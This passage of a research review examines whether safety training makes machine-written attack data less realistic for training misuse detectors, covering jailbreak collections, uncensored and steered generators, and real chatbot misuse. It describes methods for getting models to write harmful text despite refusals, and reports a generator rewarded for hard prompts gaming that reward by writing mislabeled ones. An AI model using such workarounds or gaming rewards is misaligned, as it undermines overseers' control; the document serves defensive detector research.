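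Scores fell most, by 0.43, between flawed but good characters and egoists. They fell only another 0.09 between egoists and villains, even though the villains in the test had nearly twice as many negative traits. This doesn't fit a simple account in which safety training suppresses malice, since most of the decline had already appeared with characters who were merely selfish. Yi and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and considerate makes it hard for them to portray self-interest of any kind.

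The researchers also found an average penalty of 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive traits. The differences are small but in the expected direction, and the traits models had the most trouble with included "manipulative" and "deceitful".

When models failed at manipulation, they often replaced it with open aggression. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel, one of whom tries to charm her way into the other's tower. Claude made both rulers angrier and much less dangerous. She insults him, and he threatens to send her back in pieces. The judge also penalized her for giving away valuable information and him for revealing family secrets.

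This is the finding most relevant to attack data, because it suggests that an attack weakened by safety training can still sound aggressive. Many real scams depend on patience and charm, and their messages look friendly. If models also replace manipulation with hostility when they write attacks, a detector trained on those attacks could become good at spotting threats and poor at spotting a polite request for a bank transfer. The Moral RolePlay results do not show this effect, since they involve no detectors.

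It is also unclear whether safety training causes the problem. Yi and colleagues argue that it does, and point to the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 10th of 18 on villains and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th, although both were near the top for general conversation. But this argument relies on reputation rather than a measurement of safety, and the ranking doesn't follow reputation very closely. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the last two places, while a newer DeepSeek model came second. At the step to egoists, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.48, barely more than the average, while Grok 4's fell by 0.56 and Qwen3-Max's by 0.65.

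A better test would compare the same model with and without safety training. The study didn't do this, so other explanations remain possible. Schemers may be harder to write than heroes, for people as well as models, because a schemer has to say one thing and intend another. Villains were also rare in the source material, at 2.6% of all characters, so models may have had fewer examples to learn from.

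There are other reasons the results may not carry over to attack data. A fictional villain comes with a profile and a plot, whereas an attacker's prompt usually has neither. The judges were language models, which may themselves miss some forms of manipulation. The tested models date from 2025, and several generations have followed them. The experiment gives reason to suspect that models also soften attack data, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

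### Narrowing

A model that willingly writes convincing attacks can still repeat the same few. Researchers have studied this repetition mostly in harmless text. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had only learned to predict text, with the released version, which had also gone through post-training. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant and usually includes safety training. Both versions answered each of 200 questions ten times, and the researchers grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighboring words.

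The base model's ten answers to each question fell into 9.26 groups on average, close to the maximum of ten, while the released model's fell into 3.58. All ten of the released model's answers fell into a single group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model.

The study attributes the difference to post-training. The villain study lacks this kind of comparison, but the comparison still doesn't isolate safety training, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in a consistent style. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, where some agreement between answers is desirable. Ten requests for a scam message might produce more variety than ten requests for a fact.

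Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models probably learn to give similar answers in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than in post-training. They argue that instruction tuning only reveals or magnifies this tendency. In their controlled experiments, the tuning data could bring out and strengthen the tendency but could not create it. Prompting alone also made base models converge much as assistants do.

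Both sets of measurements could be right. A base model may give varied answers when it continues a text and similar answers when the prompt puts it in the role of an assistant. If so, the comparison in *The Alignment Tax* shows when the sameness appears but not where it comes from. The two studies also don't measure quite the same thing, since Fortier and colleagues argue about similarity of meaning, while the grouping by word pairs mainly captures similarity of wording.

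Developers can force some variety into their data. López-Ávila and colleagues used 38 personas for their political prompts, from moderates to several kinds of radicals. They assigned each prompt a target length because the generator otherwise tended to write short prompts, and they rejected new prompts that were too similar to earlier ones on the same point. Such controls affect only the features that a developer thinks to vary.

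The reason generated attacks are so similar affects which model a developer should use to write them. If refusal training is the cause, a helpful-only model should write more varied attacks than a safety-tuned one, but if the cause is pretraining, helpful-only and uncensored models will repeat much the same patterns as safety-tuned ones.

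## What changes when the generator has no refusal training

If safety training makes synthetic attacks unrealistic, a generator without it should write more realistic ones. Developers also have a practical reason to try one, because safety-tuned models often refuse to write harmful text. *PersonaHate* (2026), a study of synthetic hate speech, sent 3,400 direct requests for hateful text to each of three commercial models. GPT-4o mini refused 96.2% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. Putting the requests in a different form lowered the refusal rates to 29.5%, 79.9% and 87.7%, respectively. The study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize", so a softened or hollow answer would have counted as a success.

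A generator that never refuses would solve the supply problem, but its attacks might still make poor training data. Published evidence suggests that synthetic data remains worse than human data even when the generator doesn't refuse. Few studies compare generators with and without refusals, so it is unclear how much removing refusals helps.

### Toxic text from uncensored models

*‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) studies detoxification, which means rewriting a toxic sentence politely while keeping its meaning. Models learn this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The researchers started from ParaDetox, a dataset whose toxic sentences come from people, and replaced those sentences with toxic ones from uncensored versions of five open models: two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of Qwen3, and Cogito v1.

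Each generator worked from the neutral half of ParaDetox, so the results matched the test data in subject and style. It also worked from negative film reviews, which it made toxic. The researchers then trained BART, a rewriting model, on each of the ten synthetic datasets and on the human one, and tested every version on human-written toxic sentences from ParaDetox.

The rewrites were scored on whether they were no longer toxic, kept the original meaning and read fluently. The joint score is roughly the product of those three scores.

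| Training data | No longer toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
| Synthetic, from ParaDetox | 0.794–0.868 | 0.619–0.645 | 0.844–0.862 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Synthetic, from film reviews | 0.812–0.875 | 0.472–0.559 | 0.764–0.801 | 0.322–0.362 |

All ten synthetic datasets did worse than the human one. The joint score was 5–11% lower with matched sources and 25–33% lower with film reviews.

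Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary in the synthetic data. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, compared with 293 to 386 in the synthetic datasets. The synthetic text was also repetitive. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, about two and a half times as often as the most common one appeared in the human data.

The paper's numbers don't support this explanation very well. All five generators produced more distinct insults from the film reviews than from ParaDetox, yet scored far lower with the film reviews. The film-review dataset with 386 insults, nearly as many as the human data, scored only 0.338, while the one with the fewest, 326, had the best score of the film-review datasets. Among the five matched datasets, the number of insults and the joint score are practically uncorrelated.

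Repetition isn't the main explanation for the scores either. The most common swear word made up 56% of all uses of Qwen3 32B's top five toxic terms, compared with 42% in the human data and 41% for the smaller Llama 3. The Llama data was less repetitive than the Qwen data by this measure, but it worked worse with both sources. The instructions also asked the generators to add profanity where possible, which could account for some of the heavy swearing.

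The separate scores suggest a simpler cause for the film-review results. Models trained on film reviews removed toxicity about as well as the others, but they were much worse at preserving meaning and somewhat less fluent. The researchers say that adding toxicity to text that was already negative often distorted its meaning. The smaller gap, between human data and matched synthetic data, still has no good explanation. Vocabulary may play a part, since the model trained on human data left the fewest distinct insults in its rewrites (34, compared with 36 to 49).

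The gap was also hard to see in side-by-side comparisons. The paper calls these a human evaluation, but the judge was GPT-4.1, which preferred the model trained on human data in 51–62% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

The experiment shows that a generator can comply with every request and still write worse training data than people do. It can't show whether removing refusals helped, because it had no comparison generator that still refused. The task also differs from detection, since a rewriting model has to find everything toxic in a sentence and leave the rest alone, while a detector only has to detect that something is toxic.

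The same group had earlier paired human-written toxic sentences with machine-written neutral ones, and this worked about as well as fully human data. That may be because models are particularly bad at writing toxic text, but the toxic sentence is also the rewriting model's input. Synthetic inputs, unlike synthetic outputs, create a distribution shift between training and use, so the same asymmetry could appear even if models wrote both kinds of sentence equally well.

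Synthetic toxic text can be good enough to train a detector, at least when real examples are scarce. *ToxiGAN* (2026) describes a generator built to write toxic text, with a language model guiding its training. Its output was about as toxic as the original data or more so, and in many cases it improved hate speech detectors as much as real labeled examples did. The researchers note that safety training may hold back the language-model methods they compared it with. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because their generator differs from a chatbot in many other ways.

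### Steering instead of asking

Deshpande and colleagues came closer to a direct test, because they trained detectors and compared two ways of getting bad responses from the same model. The first was to ask for them outright, using prompts they had improved over four to six rounds. The second was activation steering, which pushes the text toward a chosen trait by changing the model's internal activations as it writes. A steered model receives an ordinary request, so it has little reason to refuse.

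The researchers used OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, to generate examples of four traits: hallucination (making up facts), sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied document or going beyond it), and toxicity. For each trait, they replaced the bad responses in an existing training set with prompted or steered ones and kept the good responses. They trained a detector on each version and tested it on the original test data.

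Four steering methods at seven strengths gave 28 steered runs per trait and 112 in total. The table shows the detectors' AUROC.

| Trait | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
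| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four traits, but only 29 of the 112 steered runs beat it. Including 24 extra runs on unfaithfulness, in which the researchers steered only one layer of the model, the total is 41 of 136.

Even three wins out of four overstates steering's advantage, because it compares the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run. A developer would have to choose the steering settings before seeing the test results, probably by validation scores. With settings chosen that way, steering would still have won on sycophancy and unfaithfulness but lost on hallucination, 0.988 to 0.989.

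Toxicity is the trait most like misuse, and steering never gave the best results for it. Toxicity was also the hardest trait to induce, so the steered responses may not have been very toxic. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of this steering setup than about the value of toxic text from a model that doesn't refuse.

Neither kind of synthetic data matched the original examples on any trait. Even the best steered data closed only about a fifth of the gap between prompted and original data for sycophancy, and about half for unfaithfulness. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the original training examples and the test examples come from the same public datasets, so they share more than the trait itself.

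#### Stronger examples, weaker detectors

The study's most useful finding for developers is that stronger steering made the responses more alike. It also made the trait more obvious but the responses less coherent. The researchers measured similarity by compressing each set of responses as a computer compresses a file, because a repetitive set shrinks more. By this measure, diversity fell sharply as steering became stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and trait (they also tested a larger OLMo model for this part). The variety of words within a single response fell less, so someone who read only a few responses might not notice the repetition.

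For all four traits, data that showed the trait more strongly tended to produce worse detectors. The correlation between trait strength and the detector's AUROC ranged from −0.41 for sycophancy to −0.79 for toxicity. A developer who keeps only the synthetic attacks that look most harmful could therefore make the detector worse. The villain role-play results raised a similar worry about characters who are openly hostile when they should be scheming.

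The researchers recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of trait strength, coherence and diversity, which is low whenever any one of the three is low. This score correlated positively with detector performance for every trait, but only modestly (0.10 to 0.49), and each correlation was based on only 28 runs. Diversity seems to matter, but it explains only part of why some synthetic datasets worked better than others.

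The researchers replaced the original bad responses with synthetic ones because adding synthetic ones to the originals barely changed the detector's score, even when the synthetic data was poor. If the same is true of attacks, unrealistic synthetic examples do little harm to a developer who already has a good supply of real ones, and the quality of the generator matters most to developers who have none.

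Deshpande and colleagues warn that detectors trained on steered text may learn its artifacts, such as unusual length or repetition, and then fail on real content. They say developers must test such detectors on independent, real harmful content before using them, because held-out synthetic data isn't enough. Their own test doesn't meet that standard for attack detection because it covers bad responses from models, not attacks from users. It also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, since steering changes a response's length, style and coherence as well as the chance of a refusal, and any of these could have affected the detectors.

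### Rewritten posts and invented ones

The best result for uncensored generators comes from a check in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. The study tested whether models would translate, summarize or otherwise process harmful text that a user pasted in. That text came from an uncensored generator, so the researchers checked whether real text would have given different results.

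The researchers took 200 posts from 4chan, an online forum, that OpenAI's moderation classifier had rated harmful, and had uncensored models rewrite them. The classifier still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The researchers then gave nine models each of the 184 real posts and its rewrite, along with nine harmless tasks per text, and counted how many tasks led to a harmful response. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful responses on an average of 3.18 tasks with real posts and 3.10 with rewrites, and GPT-5.2 on 3.27 and 3.20. The largest difference for any model was about 0.1 tasks out of nine, and the researchers found no significant differences.

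But rewriting a real post is much easier than inventing an attack. The original writer had already chosen the target, the grievance and what to say about it, so the generator only had to change the wording. A generator that invents attacks must supply all of this, and safety training or limited creativity could make its ideas milder or more repetitive. The rewriting test can't reveal these problems because it was designed to keep the meaning the same.

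The researchers also left out the 16 rewrites that the classifier no longer rated as harmful. Some of these may have been softened, in which case the comparison excluded the examples that would have shown a difference. Others may have been borderline posts that any small change would have pushed below the threshold.

The outcome they measured is also a lenient test, because a large language model asked to translate a post responds mostly to its meaning, which the rewrites preserved. A small detector may rely much more on word choice, spelling or length, so it could treat the two versions differently even when large models don't.

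The study's main dataset better shows how an uncensored generator performs when it has to invent material. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 100 harmful questions in each of ten categories. The researchers threw out half because they were too similar, unrealistic or hard to understand. The generator then wrote five answers to each remaining question, 2,500 in all, and the moderation classifier rated only 1,357 of them (54%) as harmful. By that classifier's standard, the rest were too mild or off-topic to count.

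The losses were also uneven. Every category started with 250 answers, but the finished dataset contains 225 for self-harm instructions and only 46 for threatening harassment. Although the generator doesn't refuse, a quality filter seems to have skewed the dataset much as refusals can. Part of the unevenness may come from the classifier being stricter about some categories than others. The generator was small, so a stronger uncensored model might have done better.

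### What else changes along with refusals

Helpful-only and uncensored models also have flaws. Researchers recently tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two uncensored versions of Qwen. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused harmful requests often, and the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. A developer who used one of these models to write attacks could still miss the most harmful ones, and might not check for this because the model isn't supposed to refuse.

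Leaving out refusal training doesn't guarantee a generator that complies. The same researchers trained base models to follow instructions using only math conversations, and some of the resulting models often refused harmful requests. The likely reason is that the pretraining text already contains many examples of chatbots refusing.

Most of the helpful-only and uncensored models also kept complying with harmful requests when the researchers told them to refuse, even though they could follow other instructions. A detector that screens responses has to learn to recognize both refusals and harmful answers, and a generator that can't refuse on request supplies examples of only the harmful answers.

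Other flaws could affect the style of the attacks. One of the Claude models and one of the Qwen models often disowned their harmful answers when asked about them, which would spoil a long synthetic conversation with a supposed criminal. Helpful-only training also tended to make models less warm toward users who described a personal crisis. If that coldness carries over to fiction and role-play, a helpful-only model might be no better than a safety-tuned one at writing the friendly messages many scams depend on, although the researchers didn't test this.

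OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before further training. The score measures how often a model's answers show harmful values or intentions. Further training on harmless data in some cases raised it to as much as three times that level. Developers often fine-tune a generator on a few good examples before having it write thousands more. If the generator is a helpful-only model, this step could change its behavior in ways the examples don't explain.

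These side effects make it risky to attribute any difference between two generators to refusals. If a helpful-only model writes better attacks than a safety-tuned one, the cause could be its lack of refusals or something else that changed in training.

### When each label has its own author

Compliant generators can create a new problem when a developer uses them for only half of the data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan et al., 2025) describes a project at Apple to build a small detector for harmful prompts. The team generated a million synthetic prompts, half safe and half unsafe, using censored models (those with their safety training intact) for the safe prompts and uncensored models for the unsafe ones.

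This is a sensible way to avoid refusals, but it makes a prompt's label almost perfectly predictable from the model that wrote it. A detector could therefore score well on the synthetic data by recognizing the uncensored models' style, a shortcut like the one in the Android malware data.

Ilin and colleagues tested how their detector's F1 score changed as they added synthetic data to existing training sets. Their four test sets included ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts to a chatbot, and HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

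| Synthetic prompts added | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 200,000 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 500,000 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The first 100,000 synthetic prompts greatly improved the detector's performance on real users' prompts, but each further addition reduced the gain. On HarmBench, more data kept helping. The detector could have produced this pattern by relying increasingly on the generators' style, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a million synthetic prompts may have outweighed the real ones in the training data. HarmBench also contains no safe prompts, so a detector can raise its score there just by flagging more prompts. The published scores can't show which explanation is right. The researchers could have tested for reliance on style by having each model write both safe and unsafe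 prompts, at least on the topics it didn't refuse.

Realism mattered more than quantity. The researchers filtered the synthetic prompts they had made from ToxicChat, keeping those most similar to a small set of real ToxicChat examples. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. With this smaller dataset, the F1 score on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Some of the gain may come from matching this benchmark, since the real examples came from the same collection as the test, but it is still a large improvement from only removing data.

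Removing refusals also didn't stop the generator from producing mislabeled data. In another experiment, the team rewarded an uncensored model for writing prompts that were difficult for their detector. It soon learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones and vice versa, so the examples were difficult only because their labels were wrong.

Detectors for responses can also have the problem of separate authors. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety detectors, collected responses from an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests. This left too few refusals, so *Aegis2.0* added 5,200 responses in which Google's Gemma 2 27B refused or redirected the user. Many of the safe responses to harmful requests therefore come from Gemma, while the harmful ones come from elsewhere. A detector trained on this data might partly learn to recognize Gemma's style.

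### The missing experiment

To find out whether safety training makes attack data worse, researchers would need to give the same requests to one model with and without that training, train a detector on each version's output, and test both detectors on real misuse. Published studies that do all of this are hard to find.

*HarmAug* (2024) covers part of the experiment. Researchers had several language models write harmful requests, using a workaround to stop them from refusing, and trained a small safety detector on each model's output. On average, each generator's data improved the detector more than other ways of adding examples did, and the smallest generator, Google's Gemma 1.1 2B, produced the most useful data. A safety-tuned model can therefore write useful attack data once it complies. But the generators differed in more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the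 effect of that training.

Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, made the kind of matched pair that the experiment needs. They trained two versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the same public datasets, one with refusals in the data and one without. The helpful-only version had a refusal rate about 72% lower and was just as capable in general. It was also better at recognizing the more helpful of two answers when that answer was the harmful one. Many developers have a model check the quality of the generator's output, so the helpful-only version could be better at judging synthetic attacks as well as writing them. Ko and colleagues built the pair for a different purpose, to help developers train models on their own safety policies.

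With a pair like this, researchers could train the same detector on four sets of attacks and learn something from each comparison.

| Attacks in the training data | What a gain over the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| Safety-tuned version, with refused requests left out | (starting point) |
| Safety-tuned version, with extra requests until every category is full | Refusals had left harmful gaps between categories |
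| Helpful-only version | Safety training had softened or narrowed the attacks |
| Real attacks | Machine writing has weaknesses that safety training didn't cause |

Comparing the second and third rows would answer the main question, though not perfectly, because extra requests don't recover the attacks that the safety-tuned model always refuses.

The harmless prompts would have to be the same in all four datasets, and each of the two generators should write some of them. Otherwise, the detectors could classify prompts by who wrote them instead of by whether they are attacks. The researchers should also generate each synthetic dataset more than once, because Deshpande and colleagues got very different detectors from the same model by changing only how they steered it.

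The test set would be the hardest part to get. It would need real attacks that were not used in training, and the researchers would have to report how many each detector caught at a fixed false positive rate. With 1,000 real attacks, a detection rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large effect of safety training, but detecting a small one would take more attacks or a careful comparison of which attacks each detector missed.

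Academic researchers can build generators without refusal training but rarely have access to large amounts of real misuse data. The large AI companies have both, including Anthropic, which has used a helpful-only generator to write training data for its own classifiers.

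## How published attack collections compare with real misuse

Researchers outside the large AI companies mostly train and test detectors on public collections of attacks. Models wrote some of these attacks, researchers wrote others, and a few collections contain what people typed into chatbots. Comparing the collections gives some idea of whether synthetic attacks resemble real misuse, although no collection is a sample of what criminals send.

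### Who wrote the attacks

AdvBench, one of the most widely used collections, has 520 short harmful requests on subjects such as malware, fraud and weapons. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), its creators' own paper, explains in an appendix that they generated the requests with an uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of detectors, gives the same origin. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 datasets, says instead that the creators curated the requests by hand. The review is probably wrong, since it contradicts the creators' own account.

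They wrote 50 requests by hand, then repeatedly showed the model five of these, picked at random, and asked for ten new ones. If they kept everything the model wrote, they needed 52 rounds and used each handwritten request as an example in about five of them. This method can easily produce many variations on the same ideas.

The generator was uncensored, so refusals probably don't explain AdvBench's flaws. Safety training could still have had an indirect influence, because the original Vicuna was trained on conversations that users shared from ChatGPT, which is safety-tuned. The uncensored version may therefore have acquired some of ChatGPT's tendencies.

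Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 harmful tasks in *HarmBench* by hand, guided by a GPT-4 summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Of these tasks, 110 include an image, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with background material, such as a profile of a voter for the model to mislead. The other 200 are plain requests modeled on AdvBench and a similar collection.

Later collections reuse this material. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18% of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. The prompts Claude wrote for Dherin and colleagues extend JailbreakBench. Because these collections overlap, a detector that does well on all of them has passed fewer independent tests than it seems.

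WildJailbreak is much larger, with 262,000 prompt-response pairs for training models to refuse attacks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 50,050 direct harmful requests and 50,050 harmless ones that resemble them. A language model then reworked the requests using jailbreak tactics from real users' chats, producing roughly 83,000 harmful jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The jailbreaks therefore apply real users' tactics to requests written by GPT-4, a safety-tuned model.

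When Jiang and colleagues trained a chat model on only the harmful prompts, it refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A model trained on both harmful and harmless prompts refused 1.6%. The first model had apparently learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as the sign of harm.

### Overt and repetitive requests

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that an unusual number of the most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench have openly criminal or sensitive meanings, such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that even minimally capable attackers rarely write like this, because such phrases set off a model's safeguards. They also found that models' refusals depended heavily on this overt wording.

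They then measured how similar the requests were to one another. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise. For comparison, they took equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

Over 45% of AdvBench consisted of near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% was practically copied at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the math problems. HarmBench was far less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, but that was still more than the 3.5% in its math sample.

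The comparison with math problems somewhat exaggerates how repetitive AdvBench is. A math problem usually runs to several sentences, with its own names, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench request is often a single sentence that starts with a verb like "write" or "create". Short texts with the same structure tend to score as similar even when they ask for different things, so a sample of short, harmless chatbot requests would have been a fairer baseline. But the near-copies that score 0.99 are explained by how AdvBench was created, not by the length or structure of its requests.

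An uncensored model wrote the more repetitive collection, which is weak evidence against blaming repetition on refusals. It is weak because the model was an early open one working from only 50 examples, and because people, rather than a safety-tuned model, wrote HarmBench.

The complaint about overt wording is also only partly fair to HarmBench, where each entry is a goal and it makes sense to state a goal plainly. A red teamer's job is to find a prompt that gets a model to carry it out. The plain wording becomes a problem when someone uses the list of goals as a sample of attacks, for example to train a detector.

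Golchin and Wetter also make claims about how real attackers write without measuring it. They cite earlier work on deception and evading filters, but they don't compare either collection with real attacks. Several records of real use make a rough check possible.

### What people type into chatbots

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. They judged 7.1% of the prompts toxic, including jailbreaks, which made up 1.75% of all prompts. Users were not trying to trick the chatbot in about three quarters of the toxic prompts.

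This counts somewhat against the idea that real misuse is nearly always disguised. But people can ask directly without using openly criminal language, and Lin and colleagues stress that a friendly-looking question can hide harmful intent. The demo also warned users that it might publish what they typed, which gave anyone planning a fraud good reason to go elsewhere. Many of the toxic prompts may therefore have come from people who were curious, bored or testing the limits.

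Real misuse also differs from the attack collections in subject. In *WildChat* (2024), a dataset of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as toxic. HarmBench sorts its tasks into seven subjects, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation, but sexual content isn't one of them. However, the 88.51% doesn't measure sexual content's share of all misuse, because OpenAI built the classifier to find things like sexual material, hate and violence, and it would have missed most requests for help with scams or malware.

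JailbreakHub contains 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over about a year, collected by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Do Anything Now*. Of these, 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks, but that share doesn't measure how common jailbreaks are in use, because some of the sources were communities devoted to them. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of the other prompts, and were very different from AdvBench's short requests. Developing them was also a shared effort to some extent, and 28 accounts refined their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

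A posted jailbreak shows what someone thought was worth sharing, but not who used it, how often or for what purpose.

Jiang and colleagues compared real and artificial jailbreaks. They had GPT-4 list the tactics in each prompt, then merged tactics that meant the same thing.

| Source of the prompts | Prompts examined | Tactics per prompt | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats, from WildChat and a similar dataset | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
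| Jailbreaks shared online, from Shen and colleagues | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| Three automated attack methods | 398–400 each | 3.93–4.68 | 118–162 |
| Three safety-training datasets | 500 each | 1.77–2.07 | 66–84 |

The total for real chats is high partly because the sample was large. The jailbreaks shared online are a better comparison. They contained about 77 distinct tactics per 100 prompts, while the automated methods produced 30 to 41. A larger sample normally repeats tactics more often, so the real gap may be wider.

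This is the clearest published evidence that machine-written jailbreaks are narrower than human ones, but it has two weaknesses. GPT-4 worked from a starting list of 35 tactics that the researchers had found in the real chats, so it may have been better at spotting the tactics people use there. The researchers also removed simple direct requests from those chats, keeping only prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, so the figures describe only successful real jailbreaks.

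Attacks written by people can also lack variety. People recruited to attack a model wrote the attacks in HH-RLHF, the safety-training dataset with the fewest tactics per prompt. People completing an assignment may not write like users who want something from the chatbot.

Synthetic jailbreaks built from real tactics can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues trained the same chat model on different parts of WildJailbreak, then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded against it. They tested it with new jailbreaks made the same way as the training data and human-written ones from Shen and colleagues' collection.

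| WildJailbreak data used in training | New WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Human-written jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Both columns improve greatly, which means that much of what the model learned from synthetic jailbreaks carried over to human ones. But the model trained on everything was still about eight times as vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks as to synthetic ones, and a developer who tested only on synthetic ones would have missed this difference. Training only on direct requests, the kind that fill AdvBench, left the model vulnerable to most of the synthetic jailbreaks and a large share of the human ones.

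This experiment trained a chat model to refuse and did not train a detector. The human-written jailbreaks also may not have been entirely new to the model. Popular jailbreaks circulate widely, and some of the users whose tactics went into WildJailbreak had probably pasted them into their chats.

### When older detectors met chatbot users

ToxicChat's main finding was that detectors trained on other kinds of text did badly on real prompts. In 2023, most training data for toxicity detectors came from social media, where people tend to state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Google's Perspective caught 2.7%. HateBERT, a research model, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct, slightly fewer than if it had flagged prompts at random.

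Lin and colleagues then trained the same small model on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat. They tested every version on the other half. The table leaves out the two weakest datasets.

| Training data | Flags that were correct | Toxic prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% | 0.284 |
| ToxiGen (text by GPT-3) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% | 0.305 |
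| RealToxicPrompts (web text) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 0.477 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% | 0.516 |
| All six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 0.427 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% | 0.721 |

Using a few thousand real prompts gave a better score than using any of the older datasets, even though some of those were ten times as large. The best older dataset was ConvAbuse, which also came from conversations with chatbots. Combining all six older datasets gave a worse score than using ConvAbuse alone, so adding less relevant data didn't help.

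People wrote most of the older data, so machine writing doesn't explain the poor results here. The detector trained on ToxiGen, the one synthetic dataset, was far better at catching jailbreaks than those trained on the other outside datasets, although about four in five of its flags were wrong. The experiment shows that a mismatch between training data and real prompts can ruin a detector, whether people or machines wrote the data.

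The jailbreak figures are based on only about 90 examples. The ToxicChat-trained model also learned from data collected from the same demo and in the same two weeks as the test data, so its lead would probably have been smaller on messages from another chatbot's users.

Detectors have improved a lot since 2023, but the mismatch remains. The Apple detector described earlier improved far more on ToxicChat from making its synthetic prompts resemble real ones than from adding more of them.

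Detectors can also score lower on new prompts than on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested detectors on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 written for the study. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, and a detector from Nvidia fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. The researchers suspect that some detectors had been trained on the public prompts. The drop shows that public benchmarks can overstate how well a detector works. It doesn't show how detectors would do against real attackers, because the researchers wrote the new prompts themselves.

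### Misuse that looks like office work

Company reports describe people who were using chatbots to do harm, and who can't be reliably identified from the public chat logs. Much of what these people asked for was ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed.

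The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors, draft internal reports and write batches of social media comments, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). A freelance journalist who uses social media might ask for all of these things in the course of ordinary work.

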